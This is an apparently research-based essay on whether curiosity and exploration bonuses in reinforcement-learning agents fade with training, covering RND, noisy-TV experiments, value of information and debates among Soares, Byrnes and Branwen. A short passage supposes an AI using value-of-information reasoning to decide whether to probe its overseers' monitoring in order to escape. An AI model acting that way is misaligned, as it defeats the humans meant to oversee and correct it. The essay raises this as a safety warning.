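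*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of forgetting in a simple maze called MultiRoom-N6. With perfect counts, the agent reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when the counts shrank by 0.05% at each iteration, and it earned almost no reward when they shrank by 0.1%.

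Training a neural network on new data can unintentionally overwrite what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hwang and colleagues trained an agent with an RND bonus on the Atari game James Bond, in which the player moves in one direction and cannot turn back. Every episode opens with the same screen, so the agent saw that screen more often than any other, yet the bonus for it rose during training. They attribute the rise to the agent surviving longer as it improved, which meant the network trained on more and more other screens before seeing the opening screen again.

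One experiment tested this argument on a grid of 100 squares, with an agent that moved at random and could not step back onto its starting square. The random network distillation (RND) error on that square fell when every episode lasted 200 steps. It rose when the episodes gradually got longer, and also when the agent never returned to the start at all.

More memory solves the problem only if it grows faster than the world's complexity. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical paper on decision-makers with limited memory, calls a world small when this condition holds and shows that the losses from limited memory then vanish. In a big world, memory per state does not grow, and under some further assumptions, decisions eventually get worse even though total memory keeps increasing.

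In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further and treat every agent as small, because it is part of the world it is trying to learn. They propose a reward called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, they compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy, and reward the agent for behaviour that only the one still learning can predict. They prove that an agent maximising this reward does worse if it ever stops learning.

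Their experiment comes close to producing what Byrnes worries about. The agent observed only its own actions. When its policy was a deep linear network, it learned to act in a slowly shifting wave. The frozen predictor could predict the wave only briefly, while the learning one stayed accurate, so the agent kept earning the reward. When the researchers used a nonlinear network instead, the agent found no predictable pattern and its reward collapsed. Even a simple agent can therefore generate endless novelty for itself, but this does not happen automatically, and the reward here was designed never to run out.

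### How the defenders reply

Annealing the bonus weight ends the delay in the postponement example. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.05 per step and the designer halves its weight every million steps. The bonus falls below 0.0058 after a little over three million steps, and the agent then sets off for its reward, even though as much novelty remains as before. If the reward is 500 steps away, the agent sets off after between nine and ten million steps. A designer who does not know the distance can lower the weight to zero, which works for any distance.

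However, annealing assumes that the agent will eventually have explored enough, which may never happen in a big world. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) constructs a game in which it never does. An endless sequence of whole numbers is hidden from the player. In one version, a player who knows the first k numbers can recite them for a safe reward of 2ᵏ, or can recite them and guess the next number. A correct guess doubles the reward to 2ᵏ⁺¹, and a wrong one loses 2ᵏ. Only one guess in four succeeds, so guessing loses reward on average in the short term, but each success doubles the safe reward from then on.

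Arumugam and colleagues prove that neither a player who stops guessing nor one who always guesses is optimal. They conjecture that over a very long game the best player guesses about half the time and never tapers off. The task reward alone justifies this exploration, without any bonus. But the result depends on task rewards that can grow without limit. When rewards are bounded, there is always an optimal policy that eventually stops exploring.

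Even in a world that keeps growing, an agent can learn to predict new things of a familiar kind. A game may generate a new cave every minute, and a bonus based purely on counts would keep treating each one as new. But a network trained on ten thousand caves will probably predict the next one well, so a bonus based on prediction error would shrink. That bonus depends on the number of kinds of thing in the world, which may stay fixed while the number of things grows.

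*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the RND bonus disappears over time, because the network that learns to copy the frozen one becomes good enough at it in general. The paper lists this as a serious drawback, since the bonus no longer guides the agent to new places.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) give a formal version of the reply for an ideal agent. They consider environments such as a chatbot's, where a conversation never returns to the same state. Their agent explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. They prove that its probability of exploring falls to zero and that its performance approaches the best possible. The agent keeps encountering new states, but it learns less and less from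 them about the rules that produce them.

That is a strong answer to the growing-world calculation, and it shows that counting new states can greatly overstate what is left to learn. It does not answer the big world hypothesis or Rule 110, because the agent in the theorem considers every computable environment and forgets nothing, neither of which a real agent can do.

Researchers disagree about how close a real agent could come to running out of novelty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, under which an agent will always have to decide what to forget, with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models trained on different data are converging on the same underlying picture of reality. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, an agent might one day fit the world's rules into its weights, and little would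 remain new to it.

Sutton also believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give each weight in a network its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when the network trains on a new example, and would keep adding random units to learn new things. That might well stop the bonus from rising on the opening screen of James Bond, where the network had room to remember the screen but overwrote what it had learned. It would not let an agent remember all of a world larger than its memory, and Sutton does not suggest that it would.

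The defenders' remaining reply is that task rewards usually recur, whereas the postponement example has only one. By itself, repetition changes nothing. Suppose that after each success the same reward again lies 100 steps away, with nothing new on the route. Working for ever is then worth

γᴰ/(1 − γᴰ) ≈ 0.577

and collecting novelty for ever is worth β/(1 − γ) = 100β, so the threshold is still 0.0058.

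The threshold rises if the rewards come closer together once the agent has started. If the first reward is 100 steps away and later ones follow every 10 steps, the agent postpones the task only when β exceeds about 0.038, which is between six and seven times the old threshold. Novelty on the route also helps, because the agent then gives up less by setting off. It will set off as long as the bonus for staying put exceeds the bonus along the route by less than 0.0058. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pass through new rooms to reach most of the treasure, so the bonus and the task reward encourage the same behavior.

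## The argument that capable agents seek information only as a means

Information is useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease, for example, has a reason to run experiments even if nobody rewards it for learning. The first two arguments assume that agents explore because a bonus rewards them for it. On the third view, a capable enough agent will recognize that information is useful, so a built-in bonus becomes unnecessary and the designer can remove it.

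### What a test is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much an agent expects it to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should question their users, traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

Suppose an agent has to choose a coating for a batch of solar panels. The usual coating earns $60. A new one earns $100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent assigns it a 40% chance of working. The new coating would earn $40 on average, so without more information the agent chooses the usual one.

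Now suppose a perfect test is available. If the new coating passes, the agent switches and earns $100. Otherwise it keeps the usual coating and earns $60. On average that gives

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76

so the test is worth $16. The agent should pay for it at $10 and skip it at $20. If the usual coating already earned $100, no result could change the agent's choice, and the test would be worth nothing, however little the agent knew about the new coating.

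Real tests make mistakes. Suppose each test costs $5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The agent updates its estimate after every result and works out what one more test would be worth:

| Results so far | Chance the new coating works | Best choice now | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Usual, $60 | $5.60 |
| One pass | 73% | New, $73 | $7.27 |
| Two passes | 91% | New, $91 | $0 |
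| One fail | 14% | Usual, $60 | $0 |

If the new coating fails the first test, the agent stops testing. The coating might still be better, but a pass on the next test would only bring the probability of that back to 40%, and the agent would still choose the usual coating. A longer run of tests could change that choice, but would cost more than the expected gain. If the coating passes the first test and fails the second, the probability returns to 40% and the agent tests again. On average, it runs about 1.7 tests.

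A bonus for information gain would still reward the agent for testing after one fail, because another test would give it about 0.14 bits of information. The value of information, by contrast, can reach zero while the agent remains uncertain, because it depends on whether the answer could change what the agent does.

One objection is that an agent cannot calculate the value of discoveries it has not imagined. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity, for example, might find buried treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that an agent could learn how often idle investigations turn up something useful and set aside resources for them. It might look into every strange noise, but dig up odd patches of soil only when digging took little effort. Its behavior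 could be hard to tell from that of a curious agent.

### Whether an agent ever needs a curiosity drive

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until one can explain it. The second is the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans. The third is curiosity as something people enjoy and value for its own sake.

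Soares expects a powerful AI to need the behaviours that curiosity produces, but argues that this does not imply it will value curiosity for its own sake. He makes the same point about survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee has to stay out of the way of trucks, because it cannot fetch the coffee if one hits it. It can work this out without fearing death. Soares allows that an AI might develop something like a human drive, but denies that it must.

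If Anyone Builds It goes further and suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might choose to replace it, because the drive would sometimes distract it with useless puzzles. An AI without the drive would have no reason to add one, just as a person who opens car doors to get into cars has no reason to take a pill that makes opening them delightful. But the book concedes in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. Exploration bonuses are much the same kind of reward, so this concession applies to the agents that the optimists and pessimists are arguing about.

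Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives a different reason for thinking AIs can do without curiosity. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that animals are curious because of constraints that machines can escape. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the trained network of every robot cat before it, and would need only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its own body.

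Branwen lists several substitutes for curiosity. Robots can pool their experience, so that the whole fleet learns from one robot's accident. They can learn from records of the many things humans have already tried, including videos of foolish stunts. They can practise in simulation. A fleet can also explore without any robot acting in order to learn, through a method called posterior sampling. For example, if a thousand delivery robots share a model that gives one route a 70% chance of being the fastest and another 30%, about 700 robots act as though the first route were certain to be the fastest, and about 300 act as though the second were. The shared model then learns from all their trips.

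He also says that occasional random moves work surprisingly well as exploration. That depends heavily on the task, since DQN explored this way and made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. Human data can help where random moves fail. Salimans and Chen trained an agent on the same game from a single demonstration.

Byrnes disagrees with Branwen about the start of training. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential for an AI that begins with no knowledge of the world or itself, because it cannot yet work out what would be useful to learn. He calls this a bootstrapping issue. He thinks designers can probably turn the drive off once the AI is knowledgeable and competent.

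Byrnes gives the example of an AI trying to invent a better solar cell. It might look for surprises and new information exactly as a curious agent would, because it has learned from experience that this is a good way to invent solar cells. People also seek information as a means to an end. Byrnes describes reading extremely boring books because they would help him do something he cared about, even though his curiosity pulled him towards anything else.

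One objection is that circumstances change, and an AI whose curiosity had been turned off might fail to notice a fire hose that would help it rescue someone. Byrnes replies that a chess program doesn't need a separate drive to protect its queen, since it can learn from experience, or work out in each position, that losing the queen is usually bad. Likewise, if an AI's failure to look around were obvious to its designers, a sufficiently smart AI would notice it too and correct for it.

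This reply covers only an AI that is already competent. A commenter on Soares's post argues, much as Byrnes does, that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but it must first become that capable, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get it there. Byrnes and Branwen therefore differ mainly over how much an AI knows when it starts exploring. A language model trained on much of the internet may need a curiosity drive much less than a network that starts with random weights.

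### Why this does not make an agent safe

Soares is responding to the hope that any intelligent machine would have to be curious, and so would share at least one human value. If he is right, that hope is mistaken, because an agent can investigate the world skillfully in pursuit of a goal nobody would want it to have.

The solar panel calculation is the same whatever the money is for. An agent that wanted to escape its overseers could use the same arithmetic to decide whether to probe their monitoring. Higher stakes also justify more searching. If every profit in the example were a million times larger, the first test would be worth $5.6 million.

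Exploration can use vast resources even when it is temporary and purely a means to an end. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use the resources of a whole galaxy for a million years to try every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

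Removing the curiosity drive would stop it from competing with an AI's concern for people, as Byrnes wants, but the AI would still need a good goal.

### Agents that learn to explore from task reward

If exploration is only a means, agents should be able to learn it from task reward alone, and should stop when it no longer helps. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They trained a neural network to produce a bonus instead of designing one by hand. The network took an agent's entire history as input and output a reward at each step, and the agent learned only from those rewards. The researchers then adjusted the network so that new, randomly initialised agents would earn as much task reward as possible over their lifetimes.

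In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of empty rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes and moved for the next agent. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward returning to it without further exploration. Two common hand-designed bonuses, one count-based and one based on curiosity, kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which hindered it.

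The learned bonus did not always switch off for good. In another test, the agent could collect one of three objects, two of which swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the network began to penalise the agent for sticking to the object it preferred. The agent's behaviour became more varied, and it adapted quickly when the values changed. Exploration therefore lasted as long as it was useful and returned shortly before it was useful again. The network could do this only because it had been trained over many lifetimes with the same regularities. It had learned, for instance, that the rooms never contained a second goal.

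In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) removed the exploration bonus and trained a small language model to play three slot machines with unknown odds, rewarding it only for payouts. The odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average before changing. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a player who knows the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61.

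The model scored 0.04 when the odds changed after every round on average, which left little point in learning them. It scored −0.05 when its memory was too short to hold many past rounds. These results fit Branwen's claim that curiosity emerges only when an agent can remember what it learns and has time to benefit from it.

The model explored the slot machines about as well when its training gave it no credit for payouts in later rounds, even though those payouts were the only reason to explore. At least some of its exploration, then, did not come from weighing future benefits. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates of each machine's payout varied almost at random when it had little experience, which led it to try different machines. In a small maze with hidden holes, however, removing credit for later rewards cut the model's score from 0.67 to 0.41.

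Their experiment also does not resolve Byrnes's bootstrapping problem, because the model learned from records of random play. Random play soon produces all the experience an agent needs in a game with three levers, but almost none of it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used a similar idea on harder tasks. They gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after every failure. Success on a later attempt also counted towards earlier ones, with its value multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further back. The model received no bonus for novelty, but a failed first attempt could earn reward if it uncovered something that helped the second. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper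 and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

Agents learn to explore more easily than they learn when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests a small language model on a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can look inside a box before guessing, but each look shrinks the prize to a fraction γ of its value. The best policy is to guess as soon as the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to look inside that box. When given the odds, the model followed this policy 94% of the time if it could reason step by step and 20% of the time if it could not.

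This supports the idea that capable agents can work out what information is worth. But Ding and colleagues also trained the model to read data files of unknown format, with a reward that shrank each time it ran a test or a piece of code. After training on task reward alone, the model always ran a test first, whether a test reduced the reward by a little or a lot compared with trying the code. It became more flexible once the researchers supplied estimates of how likely each format was.

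Larger models also struggle to ask the right questions. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four frontier language models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated human operator knew facts that the model did not. In one task, which involved planning rides for two vehicles, the best plan depended on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. Across all tasks, the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the researchers gave them all the facts at the start.

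No agent quite fits the third position yet. The models in these experiments had no exploration bonus, yet they asked about things that could not change their decision almost as often as about things that could.

### People as a counterexample

Curiosity presumably spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but people came to value it for itself. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the popular hypothesis that curiosity is driven by the brain's internal reward signals, which evolved to support survival. They note that curiosity can occasionally override the need for food or safety. Monkeys, for example, give up juice to learn about rewards they are going to receive.

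Their example of people risking their safety comes from Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. In the first experiment, 32 people watched videos of magic tricks and then decided whether to gamble. A wheel showed their chance of winning, which ranged from about 17% to 83%. They might learn the secret of the trick if they won, but they expected an electric shock at the end of the session if they lost. They had already felt a sample shock, and the electrodes stayed attached throughout.

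The more curious people were about a trick, the more willing they were to gamble. In other rounds, the participants, who had come hungry, gambled for food, and their appetite for it had about the same effect as curiosity. A second experiment, with 29 people, found no evidence that curiosity made the odds look better than they were. In later brain-scanning experiments with 61 people, curiosity still made gambling more likely, though less strongly than appetite did.

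Learning how the trick worked would not have helped the participants with any decision, so by the calculation used for the solar panels, the secret was worth nothing. An agent that sought information only as a means would have refused every gamble. *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) reports that humans and animals often seek information that cannot help them decide anything. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama) reports that people ask for information even when it will upset them.

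Human curiosity is a problem for the argument that capable agents seek information only as a means. People are capable agents, and they want to know how a magician does a trick even when they can work out that knowing would be useless. This suggests that curiosity can persist in agents that have become intelligent enough to do without it.

The usual reply is that evolution could not switch curiosity off, whereas a designer can. Genes cannot carry what parents have learned, so every child starts out ignorant and needs the drive again. Evolution is also slow, and human curiosity has had little time to adapt to a world with science in it. At most, curiosity seems to have evolved to fade partially with age. Branwen points out that the young are much more curious than the old, who have less time to benefit from what they learn.

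An AI developer has neither problem. Byrnes suggests giving an AI a strong drive in its "childhood" and gradually lowering it to zero as better strategies take over. The developer can then copy the finished network, so the copies skip the ignorant stage.

But a preference for novelty that an agent learned early in training could outlast the bonus. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that language models might come to value useful strategies as ends in themselves, as humans did. The reply must therefore also assume that an agent's motives change when its rewards do, and only experiments on trained agents can show how far that is true.

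## Whether measured bonuses fall to zero in trained agents

Researchers can test part of this dispute directly by recording the bonus while an agent trains. In small, predictable environments, the recorded bonus usually falls close to zero. It stays higher in environments with randomness that the formula wrongly counts as novelty. Designers can also keep the bonus high, sometimes unintentionally, by rescaling it before the agent receives it.

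### Which errors shrink with data

Much of the evidence comes from RND, which rewards an agent wherever a trained network fails to copy a frozen random one. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network might predict badly:

- It has seen too few similar examples.
- The right answer is random.
- It lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- It could represent the answer, but training fails to find it.

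More data reliably reduces only the error that comes from having too few examples, which is the error a designer wants to reward. RND avoids error from random targets because it trains one network to predict the output of a frozen network, which is always the same for a given screen. It also avoids error from an inadequate model, because the designer can choose a frozen network that the trained one is able to copy. Training can still fail to produce an exact copy, so RND's error may not reach zero even on a familiar screen.

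Burda and colleagues also considered the opposite problem. If training worked too well, the network might learn to copy the frozen one on every screen, and the bonus would vanish even in places the agent had never been. To check this, they trained the network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the network had not learned to copy the frozen one everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* reports that the problem is more of a concern in longer training.

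The error also falls at different speeds for different states. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tracked the RND bonus on five of 100 states taken from an agent's experience. After equal numbers of visits, the five bonuses still differed widely. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes the same problem at the end of training, when the remaining bonuses may not match how often the agent has visited each state. The average bonus can therefore be close to zero while a few states still have large bonuses.

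Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add noise on purpose. Each time the agent visits a state, the network trains on a target μ plus random noise with variance σ². After n visits, the best it can do is to predict the average of the n noisy targets, and the expected squared distance between that average and μ is

σ²/n

The agent receives this distance as its bonus, so the bonus falls roughly as 1/n, apart from any error left by imperfect training. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,239 points, compared with 5,494 for RND. But Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus that falls as 1/n shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

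### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues trained some agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus and no task reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. Their game scores rose for a while, because reaching new rooms meant picking up keys and opening doors. But the scores did not stay consistently high, because the agents had no reason to repeat these interactions once they were familiar, as the optimists would predict.

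"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" assumes that the bonus disappears over time, so an agent has to exploit it while it lasts. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the copying network on only a fraction of the data to keep the bonus from fading faster. They used a quarter of the data with 128 copies and about 3% with 1,024. Designers can therefore partly control how quickly the bonus fades.

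They also plotted the bonus over the first episode in which an agent picked up a torch. The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The torch produced a large spike because it was new to the agent. Smaller spikes came from rare events that the agent had already experienced several times, so the bonus for those events had not fallen to zero.

Late in training, this often led agents to keep interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected all the task rewards they knew how to get reliably. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another Atari game, Pitfall!. They tentatively suggest that it happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's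 experience.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an agent that keeps interacting with skulls also keeps collecting data about them. The bonus for those interactions should eventually fall too, unless training fails to reduce the prediction error or the agent keeps finding new variations. Burda and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

The experimental design may also have given agents less reason to avoid danger. In the main experiments, a game over cut off future task rewards but not future bonuses. This was meant to keep an agent willing to attempt a risky jump into a secret room, but it also means that an agent with no more task reward within reach has little to lose by playing near a skull.

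The dancing suggests that a bonus can still direct an agent's behaviour after it has become small, at least when the agent has run out of task rewards it knows how to earn. If every other reward within reach is close to zero, a bonus of 0.02 near a skull is enough for the agent to prefer it to 0.01 in an empty corridor, so the dancing does not show that the bonus stayed large.

### Two rooms and a television

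The RND paper also compares RND with a forward-prediction bonus. For this bonus, the agent's network had to predict the frozen network's output for the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. Burda and colleagues kept everything else the same.

The difference mattered because the game was slightly random. A quarter of the time, it repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one the agent had chosen, which stops agents from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-prediction agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, its network could not predict whether one more step would take it across.

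A short calculation shows why data cannot fix this. Suppose the agent crosses with probability p, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the descriptions of the two possible next screens. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their weighted average, which still leaves an expected bonus of

p(1 − p)‖φ₁ − φ₂‖²

With p = 0.25, that is about 0.19 times the squared distance between the screens, however long the agent trains. The game repeats actions at random everywhere. A repeated action at the boundary between rooms can change the whole screen, but in the middle of a room it moves the character only slightly, so the two outcomes look almost the same.

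The final mean scores show how much this cost:

| Game | RND | Forward prediction | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with no bonus scored about six times as much as the forward-prediction agent. Burda and colleagues saw similar oscillation in Pitfall! and Private Eye. But in Venture, forward prediction did almost as well as RND, while the agent with no bonus scored nothing, so a bonus vulnerable to noise can still be useful.

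In their earlier curiosity study, Burda and colleagues turned the noisy-TV thought experiment into an actual experiment. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. It never found the goal without a bonus, but with a forward-prediction bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

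The television slowed learning drastically. But when the researchers let training run for long enough, some agents did come to reach the goal consistently.

Those agents probably left the television because they had reached the goal by chance often enough to learn that it was worth more. The bonus for watching probably had not faded, since the television's randomness keeps the bonus high. The published curves show task reward but not the bonus, so they cannot confirm this explanation. They do show that a noisy television can delay an agent for a long time without trapping it permanently.

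RND handles the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge because both possible screens are familiar, and the trained network can learn to match the frozen network's output on each. Television static is harder because nearly every picture is new to the network. Even a screen of only 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ pictures. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that when RND receives the television's pixels, it fails in much the same way as a bonus for raw prediction error.

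*Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured how noise affected exploration in a version of MountainCar where one action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The noise cut the share of the environment explored with RND from 46% to 28%. With a forward-prediction bonus, the share fell from 91% to 13%. That bonus used features designed to ignore anything the agent could not control, but here the agent could trigger the noise itself.

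### When researchers wanted the bonus to last

*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest record of bonuses fading, which the researchers were trying to prevent. They wanted agents to learn a general habit of exploring that would carry over to new environments. They pre-trained the agents without any task reward in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds containing keys, doors, boxes and balls.

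Three of the recorded bonuses, RND, ICM and RIDE, depend on trained networks. ICM rewards errors in predicting the next state. RIDE rewards an action by how much it changes the network's representation of the state, divided by the square root of a visit count that restarts each episode. All three bonuses decayed quickly because the grid worlds had simple, predictable rules that the networks soon learned. A bonus based on visit counts lasted longer, and faded most where many of the states looked alike.

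Parisi and colleagues treated this as a defect. If every reward is zero, every policy is equally good, and the learning algorithm has no reason to prefer exploring to doing nothing. Their own bonus was

i = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen the same change in its surroundings. Opening a door for the first time would therefore earn much more than bumping into a wall again. At every step, each set of counts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going back to zero. With these resets, the recorded bonus rose during training as agents learned to cause rarer changes.

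The resets had to come at random times. Resetting at the start of every episode would always make the first few states look new, and the agent might keep repeating the same opening route.

In one experiment, Parisi and colleagues pre-trained agents in a chain of rooms with unlocked doors, then tested them in ten environments without further training. Agents with resets succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for agents without them. Without resets, the bonus had fallen to zero and the agents chose their actions almost at random, so in this experiment at least, they did not keep exploring usefully.

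A further test added a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent used its "drop" action. The prediction errors of RND, ICM and RIDE still decayed quickly. This is consistent with the television experiment, because one ball's colour is a small part of what the agent sees, and the formula for the doorway gives a small remaining error when the possible outcomes look alike. The ball did attract the agent that used visit counts with random resets. "Drop" made up 22% of its actions, up from 6% without the colour changes.

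These experiments support the optimists about small, predictable worlds. They also show that designers sometimes have a good reason to keep a bonus alive.

### How rescaling can undo the decay

The prediction error can fall without reducing the bonus the agent receives. Like the curiosity study, RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, so that the same settings work in different games. This divisor shrinks as the raw bonus does.

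How much of the decay this cancels depends on whether the estimate covers all of training or only recent experience. The RND paper does not specify which, so we cannot determine from the paper alone how much the agent's bonus fell.

A simplified example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the raw bonus starts near 1 and the designer divides it by its root mean square, which is the square root of its average squared value. One version of the average includes every update so far. The other keeps 99% of the old average at each update and adds 1% of the new value, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. After 10,000 updates, the agent would receive:

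| Raw bonus after t updates | Raw value | With an average over all updates | With a recent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 1/t | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| 0.999ᵗ | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |

With the recent average, the agent receives nearly as large a bonus as it did at the start, even if the raw bonus has shrunk ten-thousandfold. An average over all updates preserves more of the decay, especially when the raw bonus falls quickly. But if the raw bonus falls as 1/√t, the standard rate for a count-based bonus, even this average turns a hundredfold drop into roughly a threefold one.

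Researchers have used both kinds of estimate with RND. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) uses a moving average with the same 99% rule, subtracting the mean error and dividing by the standard deviation. The agent then gets a positive bonus for anything more novel than its recent experience, however familiar its world has become. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) normalizes the error the same way, but computes the mean and standard deviation over all the batches so far. If errors fall steadily, a typical state late in training has an error below the lifetime average, so its bonus is negative.

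Other papers use different versions of RND. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) divides RND's error by a running mean of its absolute size. Two papers can therefore both report results for "RND" even though the bonus fades in one and hardly changes in the other.

Dividing every bonus by the same number changes how large the bonuses are relative to the task reward, but not which states earn the largest ones. A graph of raw prediction errors may therefore show a bonus close to zero while the agent still receives one large enough to compete with the task reward.

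### Bonuses built to ignore noise

Newer bonuses are designed to reward only the uncertainty that more data can remove. Caron and colleagues recorded one such bonus in MountainCar, after adding random noise to the car's movement. They estimated information gain by training several networks to predict what would happen next and measuring how much the predictions differed. With enough data, the networks can all model an outcome as random, so the differences can shrink even when none of them can predict the outcome.

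This disagreement fell towards zero during training, whether the noise was the same everywhere or stronger in some states. Ordinary prediction error and a bonus for the prediction's total uncertainty both levelled off at higher values. The car moved at random throughout, so the experiment tested the measurements, not the behaviour of an agent seeking the bonus.

In another experiment, Caron and colleagues let agents use the networks to plan ahead. With uneven noise, the information-gain agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 runs for an agent with a bonus for total uncertainty.

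*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes LPM, a bonus that rewards learning progress. LPM is the prediction error expected before the network's latest update minus the error after it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM gave similar rewards for both, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 steps. A bonus designed to subtract noise from its prediction error took about 400 steps to reach zero, and gave higher rewards for the random digits along the way. A third bonus, which compared each image with images from the same episode, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

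*Curiosity-Critic* also tests a learning-progress bonus from 1991, which compares the prediction error before and after a single update. This bonus falsely rewarded noise, and agents using it could do worse than agents moving at random. When a network trains on one frame of static, its prediction moves closer to that frame and its error there falls, even though it has learned nothing about the next frame. LPM uses a second network to estimate what the earlier error would have been on average, which makes it less sensitive to any single frame.

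Two papers from 2026 report encouraging results from narrower tests. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses a bonus based on how states follow one another over time. Its agent visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy television. The television therefore did not trap the agent, but this result does not show that the bonus fell to zero.

*CIG-RL* (2026) trains an agent to locate a source from noisy sensor readings, and rewards errors in predicting the agent's beliefs about the source. The recorded bonus settled down in both of the high-noise settings tested. According to the paper, an agent can still explore too much if it trains on old samples stored with their earlier, high bonuses. Those bonuses can therefore keep affecting training after newly measured ones have fallen.

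According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), researchers still do not know how to train a compact description of the world that makes surprise bonuses robust to irreducible noise.

Even a bonus that handles noise well can rise again after falling. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* also measured the LPM bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where it gradually decayed as the agent ran out of new places it could reach. At around 20 million steps, the agent entered a region it had never seen, and the bonus spiked again.

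## Whether task reward and annealing keep the bonus small

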